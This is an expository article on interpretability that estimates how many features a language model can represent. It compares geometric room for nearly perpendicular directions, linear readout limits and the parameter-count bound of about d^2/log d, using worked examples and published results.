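# How many features a language model can represent: the limit set by the square of its width, and the evidence from memorisation

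## What is being counted: width, features and parameters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such predictions by what happens inside the network. Much of it relies on the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input that the model tracks, such as whether the text is in French or a bracket is still open. A complete list of a model's features would be something like a dictionary for its internal states, but nobody knows how long it would have to be. By one argument, from geometry, the number of features could grow exponentially with the size of the model's internal vectors (its width). By another, based on the number of trained values in the model (its parameters), the limit is only about the square of the width. Much of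 the disagreement comes from the word "feature", so any estimate has to define the word first.

### The residual stream and its parameters

Nearly all language models today are transformers, stacks of layers that successively update one vector per token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its number of coordinates, $d$, is the model's width.

The stream starts as a row of the embedding matrix, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer then changes the vector twice. The attention block comes first and moves information between tokens. It multiplies the streams of the current token and the earlier ones by three matrices (query, key and value), and a layer "reading" the stream means just this multiplication. It then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the stream, which is called "writing". The second block,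 the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each token separately. One matrix turns the $d$ numbers into $4d$ numbers, called neurons. An activation function then acts on each neuron separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix turns the neurons back into $d$ numbers, which the block adds to the stream.

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream after the last block equals the embedding plus all the updates. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University website, argues that this additivity is weaker than linearity, and that the stream, though often called linear, is not linear with respect to anything that gives researchers much leverage. This seems right, since each update is a nonlinear function of the stream below it. Counting features requires only additivity, under which a token's features share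 the same $d$ coordinates at every depth.

The matrices also give the number of parameters, $P$, the trained numbers in the model. Each of the four attention matrices has $d$ rows and $d$ columns (models split them among several attention heads, but the sizes add up to that), which makes $4d^2$. The two MLP matrices have $4d^2$ entries each, another $8d^2$. So

$$P \approx 12 \times \text{depth} \times d^2 .$$

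GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers. The formula gives it 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. The formula is less accurate for small models. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and 12 layers, for which the formula gives 85 million parameters, but the model has 124 million. Nearly all of the difference is the embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The formula can also badly underestimate $P$ for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLP blocks in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. These models can have many times more parameters at the same width and depth, so inferring $P$ from $d$, or $d$ from $P$, requires first checking whether the model has experts.

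### Features as directions, and superposition

On the most common view a feature corresponds to a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of the stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate it with word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. In symbols, if feature $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the layer holds the vector

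$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_F w_F ,$$

where $F$ is the number of features. To read feature $i$ back, a later layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$.

Elhage and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about networks, and they were open about being unsure what a feature is. They considered three working definitions and wrote the paper with the last in mind, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large model would represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition is helpful for thinking about features, but it can't be used to count them, because nobody has the larger model to examine.

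If all the directions are at right angles, $d$ dimensions hold $d$ features, and each dot product gives exactly the strength of its feature. Superposition means representing more features than dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example with three arrows of length 1 in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without error.

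The readings become inaccurate when several features are active together. With two features at strength 1, both readings drop to $\tfrac12$, so the reader finds the right features at half their strength. With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the layer holds the same zero vector as when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart. Interference is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features. It does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is why sparsity matters throughout this subject.

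Trained networks find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, up to all five, arranged in a pentagon.

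The pentagon shows the interference that this packing causes. Neighbouring arrows have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so a single active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The network needs a negative bias (a constant that it adds before the ReLU) to remove these readings. This works when only one feature is active. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their own readings fall to 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only that inactive feature has a reading above zero.

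Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition prevents people from claiming a million features just by choosing a million directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and the quadratic claim

Researchers don't know a real model's directions in advance, so they usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a large sample of activations from one layer. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which produces a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction for each latent and reconstructs the vector as a sum of the directions whose latents are not zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction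 error and the size of the latents, so that the decoder uses only a few directions for each input. Many papers also call latents features, although a latent may not match a feature of the model.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 Anthropic moved on to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Those sizes prompted the claim that the following sections examine. Robert AIZI expressed surprise at them in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (LessWrong, 3 June 2024). AIZI's own team had mostly used two latents per dimension. Anthropic had not published Sonnet's width, but if it equalled GPT-3's, the largest dictionary had more than two thousand latents per dimension.

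In a reply included in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, LawrenceC said that the sizes made sense. LawrenceC appears to be the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, whose profile on the sister site Alignment Forum has nearly the same biography. According to the reply, theoretical work and experiments on memorisation both suggest that models seem "able to 'know' O(quadratically) many things, in the size of their residual stream". In mathematics, O means growth no faster than a constant times the expression after it, so the claim is that the number of things a model can know grows at most like $d^2$.

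That is a passing remark in a comment thread, not a theorem, and the quotation marks around "know" leave it unclear what the square counts. This ambiguity matters in the rest of the thread. Another commenter started from bits of memorised information instead of width and estimated about seven times as many features as LawrenceC, but doubted that scaling up sparse autoencoders could find "all the features" in any meaningful sense. LawrenceC replied that models probably exploit structure in the world to know more with fewer memorised bits, and that they perhaps disagreed about what "memorized info" meant.

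### Five things one could count

At least five quantities pass under the name "number of features", and they grow with width in different ways.

1. Directions that fit in a layer. If any two may overlap by up to a small fixed amount, their number grows exponentially with $d$.
2. Features that a later layer can read out. With a fixed number $k$ of features active at once, this too can grow exponentially with $d$; but $k$ itself can rise only about as fast as $\sqrt{d}$ if one linear map must do all the reading, leaving logarithms aside.
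3. Features that the network computes. At fixed depth the limit is about $d^2$, again up to logarithms.
4. Facts that the weights store. These grow in proportion to $P$, and so like $d^2$ at fixed depth.
5. Latents in a dictionary. These have no law of growth with $d$, because the researcher chooses the number before training begins.

The sentence "The capital of France is" illustrates the differences between these quantities. Somewhere in the stream, a direction stands for France. A wide layer easily has room for this direction, since it has room for astronomically many. To be useful, the direction must be readable by a later matrix despite whatever else is active at the same token. Earlier weights must also compute when the direction should be active, from the token "France" but perhaps also from "the country whose flag is the tricolour". The fact that Paris is the capital is an association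 stored in the weights, where it remains even while the model works on a cake recipe. One feature can serve many facts (France has a currency, a president and a longest river), so a count of facts can't be converted into a count of features without knowing the ratio between them.

A dictionary may contain one latent for France, separate latents for French politics and French food, or none of these. Anthropic's three dictionaries described the same layer of the same model, with the same width, but the largest had thirty-four times as many latents as the smallest. The size of a dictionary alone is therefore no evidence of how many features the model has, and that evidence has to come from how well the latents work.

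### Exponential or quasi-quadratic

People have already misunderstood each other when arguing about these counts. An earlier forum exchange was about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. It works on pairs made of a statement and its negation. A direction has a low loss if the probabilities it gives the statement and its negation add up to about one and are not both close to one half.

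One participant had constructed an example in which exponentially many directions reached a low loss, and concluded that a model could hold exponentially many "truth-like features". Another replied that a model could not hold exponentially many features of any kind, because information theory limits the number of features to growing at most in proportion to the number of parameters. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows like $d^2$, where $d$ is the model's width. The second participant also cited a paper according to which the best depth for a transformer grows with the logarithm of its width, and so put the limit at order $d^2 \log d$, or "quasi-quadratic" growth.

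Both can be right, as a toy case shows. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates and only the first varies across the test statements, taking the value $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. A probe along the first axis separates the two perfectly. So does a probe along any other direction with a nonzero component along that axis, if the probe rescales its output. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and almost all of them satisfy the criterion in this way, even though the network has computed only one property and used very few parameters to do so.

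The participant who counted directions had therefore answered the question of how many directions would pass a given test. That was a fair question to ask about CCS, since a method that can pick any of exponentially many directions may pick the wrong one. The participant who counted parameters had instead answered how many separate things the network can have learned to track. The quasi-quadratic side was wrong to say "any kind of feature", because the network uses no parameters for directions that merely pass a test, so its parameter count doesn't limit how many of them there can be.

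The quasi-quadratic side came close to this diagnosis in a later edit, which suggested that the opponent used "feature" for the total number of distinguishable states. The number of states does differ from the number of properties by a logarithm. A model that tracks 20 independent yes-or-no properties can be in $2^{20}$ states, a little over a million, but a reader needs only 20 entries to describe any of them. However, the opponent had said "a direction in activation space" and meant it, which is a third notion of a feature.

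A further comment tried to repair the parameter claim by restating it as a limit on computation, saying that a model cannot compute more useful and "different" things than a constant times its number of parameters. The commenter added that whether this is true would depend strongly on how one defined "different". The definition does matter, because the sum of two features is a third direction, which a linear readout can obtain without the model computing anything more. A limit on the count therefore needs a rule that excludes features obtained this way, for example that each feature could have been any of many functions, independently of the rest. The proof of the limit uses a condition of this kind.

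### Seven kinds of capacity

Researchers still have not settled on one meaning of "capacity". The survey by Shi and colleagues lists seven different quantities that are discussed under that name. The table shows them, with $d$ for width, $F$ for the number of features and $k$ for the number active at once.

| Quantity | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | $F/d$ | Nothing by itself; it counts candidate directions per dimension |
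| Feature capacity | $C_i = 1/\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ for directions of length 1; the $C_i$ add up to at most $d$ | How features share out the dimensions |
| Welch bound | Largest overlap is at least $\sqrt{(F-d)/(d(F-1))}$ | The worst overlap between two directions |
| Linear-access width | $d$ of order $k^2 \log F$ is enough, at a fixed error | Reading every feature with one linear map |
| Sparse-recovery width | $d$ of order $k \log(F/k)$ is enough | Reading features with a slower, optimising decoder |
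| Information-theoretic capacity | $\log_2 N \le d \log_2(1 + 2R/\delta)$ for coordinates of range $R$ and resolution $\delta$ | The number $N$ of states that one can tell apart |
| Computational capacity | $F$ at most of order $d^2/\log d$ | Yes-or-no features that a network of fixed depth can compute |

The "capacity" of a layer can thus be linear, quadratic or exponential in $d$, depending on the definition. Feature capacity gives the linear answer. The three arrows at 120 degrees have $C = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ each, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions. The five arrows of the pentagon have $\tfrac25$ each, which also adds up to 2. However many features a layer holds, this measure divides the same total, $d$, among them. Information-theoretic capacity gives the exponential answer. If each coordinate can take $2^{16}$ distinguishable values, a layer of GPT-3's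 width can be in up to $2^{196{,}608}$ states, but this number has no bearing on how many entries a dictionary of features needs.

The last row includes both sides of the forum exchange. Shi and colleagues take it from a result by Adler and Shavit, who show that just to represent $F$ yes-or-no features, a network needs a width of order $\log F$, so $F$ can be exponential in the width. A network that can compute any member of a specified family of such features is limited to about $d^2/\log d$ of them at width $d$. The forum version of this limit was $d^2 \log d$, and it let depth grow with width, while the theorem holds depth fixed. At GPT-3's width, with logarithms to base 2, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 185, so "about the square" is only a rough description of the limit.

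The table's linear-access row contains a second square, $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of active features. To have twice as many features active at once and still read them all with one linear map, a layer needs about four times the width. Because $k^2$ concerns only the features active at once, it does not support the quadratic claim that a layer of width $d$ yields $d^2$ features.

### When one direction is not one feature

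All seven quantities assume that the features form a list, but some properties fit this assumption badly. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. The circle needs two directions, and it could be counted as one feature (the day), two (the coordinates in the plane) or seven (a yes-or-no feature for each day). A sparse autoencoder with enough latents might even divide the circle into dozens of short arcs and report a latent for each. Elhage and colleagues discuss multidimensional features in an appendix. They also note that networks with several layers can use nonlinear representations, though they expect these to be inefficient.

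This problem affects a limit based on parameters less than one based on geometry. A parameter limit concerns how much training can store in the weights, and the circle of days takes up the same number of weights however we divide it. But to convert that limit into a number of features, we have to decide how many parameters one feature needs, and the circle makes that decision seem rather arbitrary.

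The length of a dictionary should match the number of features the network computes. Far more directions than that would fit in a layer, and the number of latents in an existing dictionary is whatever its makers chose. Facts stored in the weights matter because researchers can measure them, which nobody can yet do for features directly. A count also needs to specify whether it covers one layer or the whole model. People describe both $d^2$ and the parameter count $P$ as growing with the square of the width, but for a model of GPT-3's shape $d^2$ is 151 million, the size of a single square matrix, and $P$ is 1,152 times that. If one layer computes a feature and the residual stream carries it unchanged through the next fifty, it counts once for the whole model but appears fifty-one times across dictionaries made layer by layer.

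## How many features can be read from one layer

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its width $d$, but whether a later layer can read a feature from each one depends mostly on how many features are active at once.

### How many directions fit

The easiest way to find nearly perpendicular directions is to pick them at random. If each feature gets a vector of $d$ coordinates, each set to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ by a coin toss, every vector has length 1. The overlap (dot product) of two such vectors is the average of $d$ random signs, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$. At a width of 8,192, which several large open models share, the standard deviation is 0.011, or about 0.6 degrees away from a right angle.

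With many features, however, some pairs will overlap much more than the typical pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, says that a given pair overlaps by $\mu$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $F^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair at all overlaps this much is below $F^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this number is less than 1, at least one choice of signs keeps every overlap under $\mu$. Such a choice therefore exists whenever

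$$F < e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

For a width of $d = 8{,}192$ and a permitted overlap of $\mu = 0.1$, this allows about 780 million directions. Doubling the width squares that number, to about $6 \times 10^{17}$. Doubling the permitted overlap instead raises the original number to the fourth power, about $4 \times 10^{35}$.

Papers on superposition usually derive this exponential growth from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. According to the lemma, a linear map can send any $F$ points into a space whose dimension is proportional to $\log F$ while changing the distances between them only slightly. Such a map can send $F$ perpendicular unit vectors in $F$ dimensions to nearly perpendicular vectors in far fewer dimensions.

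The Welch bound works in the other direction and gives the smallest worst overlap that even a perfect arrangement could have. Take the $F \times F$ matrix of all overlaps. It has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $F$. Since the vectors have only $d$ coordinates, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at $F^2/d$, when those $d$ are equal. This sum is also the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the ones on the diagonal leaves at least $F(F-d)/d$, spread over $F(F-1)$ entries, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average. So

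$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}} .$$

The three arrows at 120 degrees meet this bound exactly, at $\tfrac12$. For five arrows in a plane the bound is 0.61, but the worst overlap in a pentagon is 0.81 in size. An arrangement can meet the bound only if all its pairs overlap equally. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that at most $d(d+1)/2$ vectors can do that, which is three in two dimensions. This limit grows with the square of $d$, but it applies only to vectors with equal overlaps, and a layer can hold far more vectors if their overlaps may differ.

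When $F$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound levels off at $1/\sqrt d$, so we can learn very little from it about how crowding gets worse as features are added.

### Why room for directions is not enough

When a later layer reads one feature, every other active feature adds interference equal to its strength times its overlap with the feature being read. If no overlap exceeds $\mu$ and no strength exceeds 1, the error is at most $k\mu$ for $k$ active features. The error can come close to $k\mu$ if the overlaps are all large and have the same sign.

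Guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon$ on every input in this way requires overlaps of at most $\varepsilon/k$. Putting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ into the earlier formula gives

$$F < e^{d\varepsilon^2/(4k^2)} .$$

For a fixed number of active features $k$, the number of features still grows exponentially with width, but the exponent is inversely proportional to $k^2$. A reader can tell an absent feature (strength 0) from a present one (strength 1) only if the error is at most 0.5. With that error and a width of 8,192, the formula allows 780 million features if five are active, but only 167 if ten are active. The guarantee is useless for ten active features, because giving each feature its own perpendicular direction would allow 8,192 features with no interference.

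Some arrangements of directions are better than random ones, but they can improve this kind of guarantee only so far. By the Welch bound, the worst overlap among many more than 8,192 directions is at least about 0.011, so adding up worst overlaps can't certify more than 45 active features at an error of 0.5. Shi and colleagues point out that this limits only one method of proof. A method for reading a feature might use a vector other than the feature's own direction, which the argument from overlaps doesn't cover.

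### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved a limit that does cover it. They separate two claims that researchers had often combined. Linear representation, the picture used so far, means that the layer's vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe, a vector whose dot product with the layer's vector gives the feature's strength to within $\varepsilon$.

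A probe can differ from the direction it reads. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6, 0.8)$, so they overlap by 0.6. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe $(0, 1.25)$ does the reverse, so both readings are exact. Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which linear probes can read every feature even though all the directions share one large component and so point almost the same way. This needs long vectors, though. If directions and probes all have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

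The width that a layer needs then depends on the decoder. Without the requirement of linear probes, the problem is one of compressed sensing, the recovery of a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction written for mathematicians, presents this as the nearest classical analogue of superposition. A standard decoder considers all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, random ones for instance, it recovers every list with at most $k$ nonzero entries exactly, at a width of order

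$$k \log (F/k).$$

This decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a layer can't do with one matrix multiplication. For a single set of linear probes, Garg and colleagues show that a width of order $k^2 \log F$ is enough and that a width of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log (F/k)$$

is necessary, both for a fixed error.

The proof that $k^2 \log F$ is enough uses the argument of the last two subsections, with random signs for the directions and each direction serving as its own probe. The proof of the lower limit starts from the $F \times F$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the response of probe $i$ to direction $j$. The diagonal entries are close to 1 because every probe must respond to its own feature, and the rank of the matrix (the number of its independent rows) is at most $d$. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries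 elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed $\varepsilon/k$.

A single such entry is harmless, so the proof requires many in the same row. Garg and colleagues apply Alon's result to every subset of $F/(4k+1)$ features and conclude that each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. They draw a graph in which a line joins each interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every subset of that size contains a line must have many lines, enough here that some probe $i$ responds to at least $2k$ other features with magnitude above $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. If an input activates only $k$ features with same-sign responses, the reading for feature $i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, although feature $i$ is absent. The probes therefore fail on that input, so the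 width must be larger than assumed.

These results involve the square of $k$, not of $d$. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the limit much. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where a probe only has to give a higher reading whenever its feature is on.

### A worked example with 67 million features

If a layer of width 8,192 has 67 million features, each with a random direction, there are about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ pairs of features. The number of features here is the square of the width, which is roughly what the parameter argument in the next section permits. Overlaps between random directions closely follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8192}$. Among that many pairs, the largest overlap is about 8.1 standard deviations from zero, or $8.1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.09$. Five active features could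 then produce an error of at most 0.45, but with six the bound rises to 0.54, so the worst-case guarantee at an error of 0.5 covers only five active features.

On most inputs, though, the overlaps have different signs and largely cancel. For $k$ active features of strength 1, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 50 active features this is 0.078, so an absent feature reads above 0.5 only if the interference exceeds 6.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. Across 67 million features, that gives about 0.005 false readings per input, or one in every 200 inputs.

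With 100 active features, the standard deviation is 0.11 and the threshold is only 4.5 standard deviations away. About three in a million absent features exceed it, which produces roughly 200 false readings. The reader would still detect nearly all of the 100 active features, but two thirds of its detections would be false.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Expected false readings above 0.5 per input |
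|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | none possible |
| 50 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| 67 | 0.090 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.110 | about 200 |
| 200 | 0.156 | about 46,000 |

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves more generally that a width of order $k \log F$ is enough if linear probes only need to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in this regime. In the example, a rough version of the rule, $k \approx d\varepsilon^2/(2 \ln F)$, gives 57 active features, not far from the 67 at which the first false reading appears.

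Some inputs with 50 active features still cause serious errors. For any absent feature, activating the 50 features whose directions lean most towards its own would give it a reading of about 2.8. Such a combination will practically never come up by chance, but text doesn't activate features at random, and related features may well have related directions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that this kind of structure is everywhere, because two-dimensional maps of sparse autoencoder directions are full of structure, whereas randomly scattered directions would produce a random mess. Training could also use structure to reduce interference, by separating features that often occur together. So 50 or so is a reasonable guess for a layer of this kind, but it could be too high or too low.

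The example also depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the 50 active features have strength $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the 67 million readings has a squared error of about 0.006, which adds up to 410,000. Always answering zero would give a total squared error of only 50. Other linear readouts can't do much better than that. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues give for uncorrelated features of equal variance, every linear readout leaves at least a fraction $(F-d)/F$ of the variance unexplained, which is 99.99% here.

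The readings are useful only because a threshold can discard the small ones. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension, where the layer holds the first feature minus the second. The best linear readout explains half of the variance of each feature, however rarely the features are active. A pair of ReLUs, one for positive values and one for negative, makes errors only when both features are active, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. A poor squared-error score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from the layer.

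### Estimates for real models

People who have put numbers on real models have measured quite different things. *How much superposition is there*, a LessWrong post, examines whether a synthetic benchmark for sparse autoencoders is crowded enough to be realistic. The benchmark, which the post's author helped to build, has 16,000 features in 768 dimensions. Assuming that directions are random, the post calculates each vector's largest overlap with any other and averages the results. The average is 0.14 for the benchmark, higher than the figure of about 0.08 for ten trillion vectors in 8,192 dimensions. The author chose ten trillion as a ceiling, roughly one concept for each token of a typical training run. The calculation uses no trained model and does not show how many features are active together.

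For moderate numbers of vectors, careful placement seems to reduce the overlaps considerably, although the post claims it would hardly do so. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used gradient descent to spread out up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions. For the largest case, his fitted formulas give a worst overlap of about 0.088 for random vectors and 0.026 for optimised ones.

Guha wanted to estimate how many directions real models have room for, which requires a value for the overlap that a model tolerates. He took it from the token embeddings of dozens of open models. In many of them, the similarities between pairs of tokens cluster around zero, with a tail of related pairs such as "cat" and "cats". Guha set the tolerance at two standard deviations above the mean, as a rough boundary between accidental and meaningful similarity, and assumed that features obey the same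 tolerance. His optimised vectors suggested the formula

$$F \le d\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.29} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For the estimates themselves he used a version with four fitted constants. Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.0645, gets about 40 million directions.

Small differences in tolerance change these estimates greatly. Among three models of width 8,192, the estimate is 44 million directions for Llama 3.1 70B (tolerance 0.044), 8.5 billion for Qwen 2.5 72B (0.061), and $8 \times 10^{15}$ for Llama 2 70B (just under 0.1). The choice of formula matters as much. The one-constant formula above gives 1.9 billion directions for Llama 3.1 70B and about $10^{31}$ for Llama 2 70B. Both formulas fit the experiments well, but the experiments stopped at 32,000 vectors.

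The tolerance is also a problem, because the formula requires the *largest* overlap in a set of vectors, whereas Guha uses two standard deviations, which a few per cent of the pairs exceed. Overlaps between random vectors have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so his method would give a tolerance of $2/\sqrt d$ whether there were a thousand vectors or a trillion. At width 8,192, the one-constant formula would then give about 180,000 directions in both cases. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and that they estimate how many directions could fit, not how many a model uses. He considers comparisons between models informative, but even that seems doubtful given how the tolerance is set.

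Guha excludes a second group of models, whose embeddings have an average similarity well above zero, arguing that such embeddings can't serve as distinguishable directions. But vectors that share a large component can still be easy to read, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues. Gemma 7B has a tolerance of nearly 1 by Guha's measure, and a more natural conclusion is that the measure doesn't suit this model.

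Liu and colleagues studied how the geometry of features affects the loss, the error that training minimises. They trained variants of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 1,000 features, with widths $d$ from 10 to 100, and used weight decay (a training term that shrinks weights) to control how many features the model represented. When the model represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how often the others occurred. When it represented nearly all of them and their frequencies were fairly even, the loss fell in proportion to $1/d$. This is because the loss then comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlap between feature directions, and the average squared overlap is about $1/d$.

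They then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The matrix that turns the final stream into predictions has one row per token, and the average squared overlap between rows also fell roughly as $1/d$. They subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, fitted the rest as a power of the width, and found an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$.

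This is decent evidence that the tokens' vectors are in superposition, but it doesn't show how many features a model has. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature, which set the count equal to the vocabulary size. They couldn't have inferred the count from the overlaps either. By the calculation behind the Welch bound, $F$ evenly spread vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $(F-d)/(d(F-1))$, which is about $1/d$ whether $F$ is a million or a trillion. The match in exponents also has other possible explanations, since larger models are deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its share might scale in a similar way.

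*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same toy model, found that the $1/d$ law holds only above a critical width. Below that width, models represent only some of the features, and their loss depends weakly on width. Above it, they represent every feature, and the loss scales roughly as $k^2/d$. The worked example suggests that the $k^2$ could come from adding up the errors of the $k$ active readings. Each has a squared error of about $k/d$, so the total is about $k^2/d$ if the bias removes the readings of absent features.

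### Mistaking room for features

The exponential count is the number of nearly perpendicular directions a layer has room for, but people often quote it as the number of features a model has. A layer with random, untrained weights has room for just as many of these directions as a trained layer of the same width, though it has learned no features. If Guha's figure for Llama 2 70B were a number of features, the model would have more than 100,000 features for every parameter, and about 800 times as many as the forum post's ceiling of one concept per training token.

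The model also needs weights to compute each feature and to respond to it. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has only as many linear probes as it has neurons. With a stream of width 8,192, a standard MLP block has 32,768 probes, but the stream could hold 67 million readable features, so the block can't have a separate neuron for each.

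## Why the parameters limit features to about the square of the width

If a layer has room for far more directions than a network could use, something else must limit the number of features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found that the weights impose such a limit, because a network cannot have more behaviours than its weights have settings. This limit gives the $d^2/\log d$ in the earlier table of capacities. The argument assumes almost nothing about how neural networks work, so it is hard to fault as mathematics, but it is much less clear whether its assumptions fit the features of a language model.

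### Counting weight settings

Suppose that everything about a network is fixed except its weights. The fixed parts include the number of layers, the activation function, the directions that stand for the input features, and the decoder that reads the output features. Suppose also that for each of $M$ different functions, some setting of the weights makes the network compute it. Two functions can't share a setting, because the same weights give the same outputs on every input. A network with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has $2^{bP}$ settings, so

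$$bP \ge \log_2 M .$$

Adler and Shavit prove this by imagining that Alice wants to send Bob one of $M$ messages. They have agreed on a list that pairs each message with a different function, and Alice sends the weights of a network that computes the right one. Bob runs the network on every possible input, sees which function it computes, and looks up the message. Telling $M$ messages apart takes at least $\log_2 M$ bits, so the weights cannot always take fewer.

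Their version lets the strings of weights vary in length, so a few functions may have short ones. But there are so few short strings that fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than $\log_2 M$.

The proof holds for any activation function and any wiring. Adler and Shavit also allow the output to depend on the weights and the input in a way that no computer could calculate. However, the proof applies only to families of functions, because an engineer could build any single function into the fixed parts of the network, and the network would then need no adjustable weights.

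### A million pairwise ANDs

Adler and Shavit apply the count to a simple family of functions. The network receives $m$ yes-or-no input features, and each of its $F$ output features is the AND of two of them, which is on only when both inputs are on. One output could be "the text is in French and a bracket is open". The inputs form $K = m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and each function in the family is an ordered list of $F$ different pairs. With four inputs and two outputs there are six pairs, so the family has $6 \times 5 = 30$ functions. Since $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$, the weights must hold at least 5 bits.

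With 10,000 inputs there are 49,995,000 pairs. Specifying one of them takes about 25.6 bits, and specifying a million of them in order takes about 25.6 million bits. If each weight stores 2 bits, the network needs 12.8 million weights, or one square matrix about 3,600 wide.

The 2 bits per weight are an assumption, roughly in line with measurements on trained models. The proof itself allows a weight to use its full precision. At 16 bits per weight, a matrix about 1,260 wide would be enough.

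The general formula follows from two estimates of the family's size. Any $F$ pairs can appear in $F!$ orders, so the family needs at least $\log_2 F!$ bits, which is about $F\log_2 F - 1.44F$. In the other direction, if every input appears in at least one AND, there are at most $2F$ inputs and fewer than $2F^2$ pairs, so each choice costs at most $1 + 2\log_2 F$ bits. The requirement is therefore of order $F \log F$ bits. A network of $L$ square matrices of width $d$ has $Ld^2$ weights, so

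$$F \log_2 F - 1.44F \le b\,L\,d^2 .$$

If $b$ and $L$ stay fixed while $d$ grows, $F$ can grow only in proportion to $d^2/\log d$.

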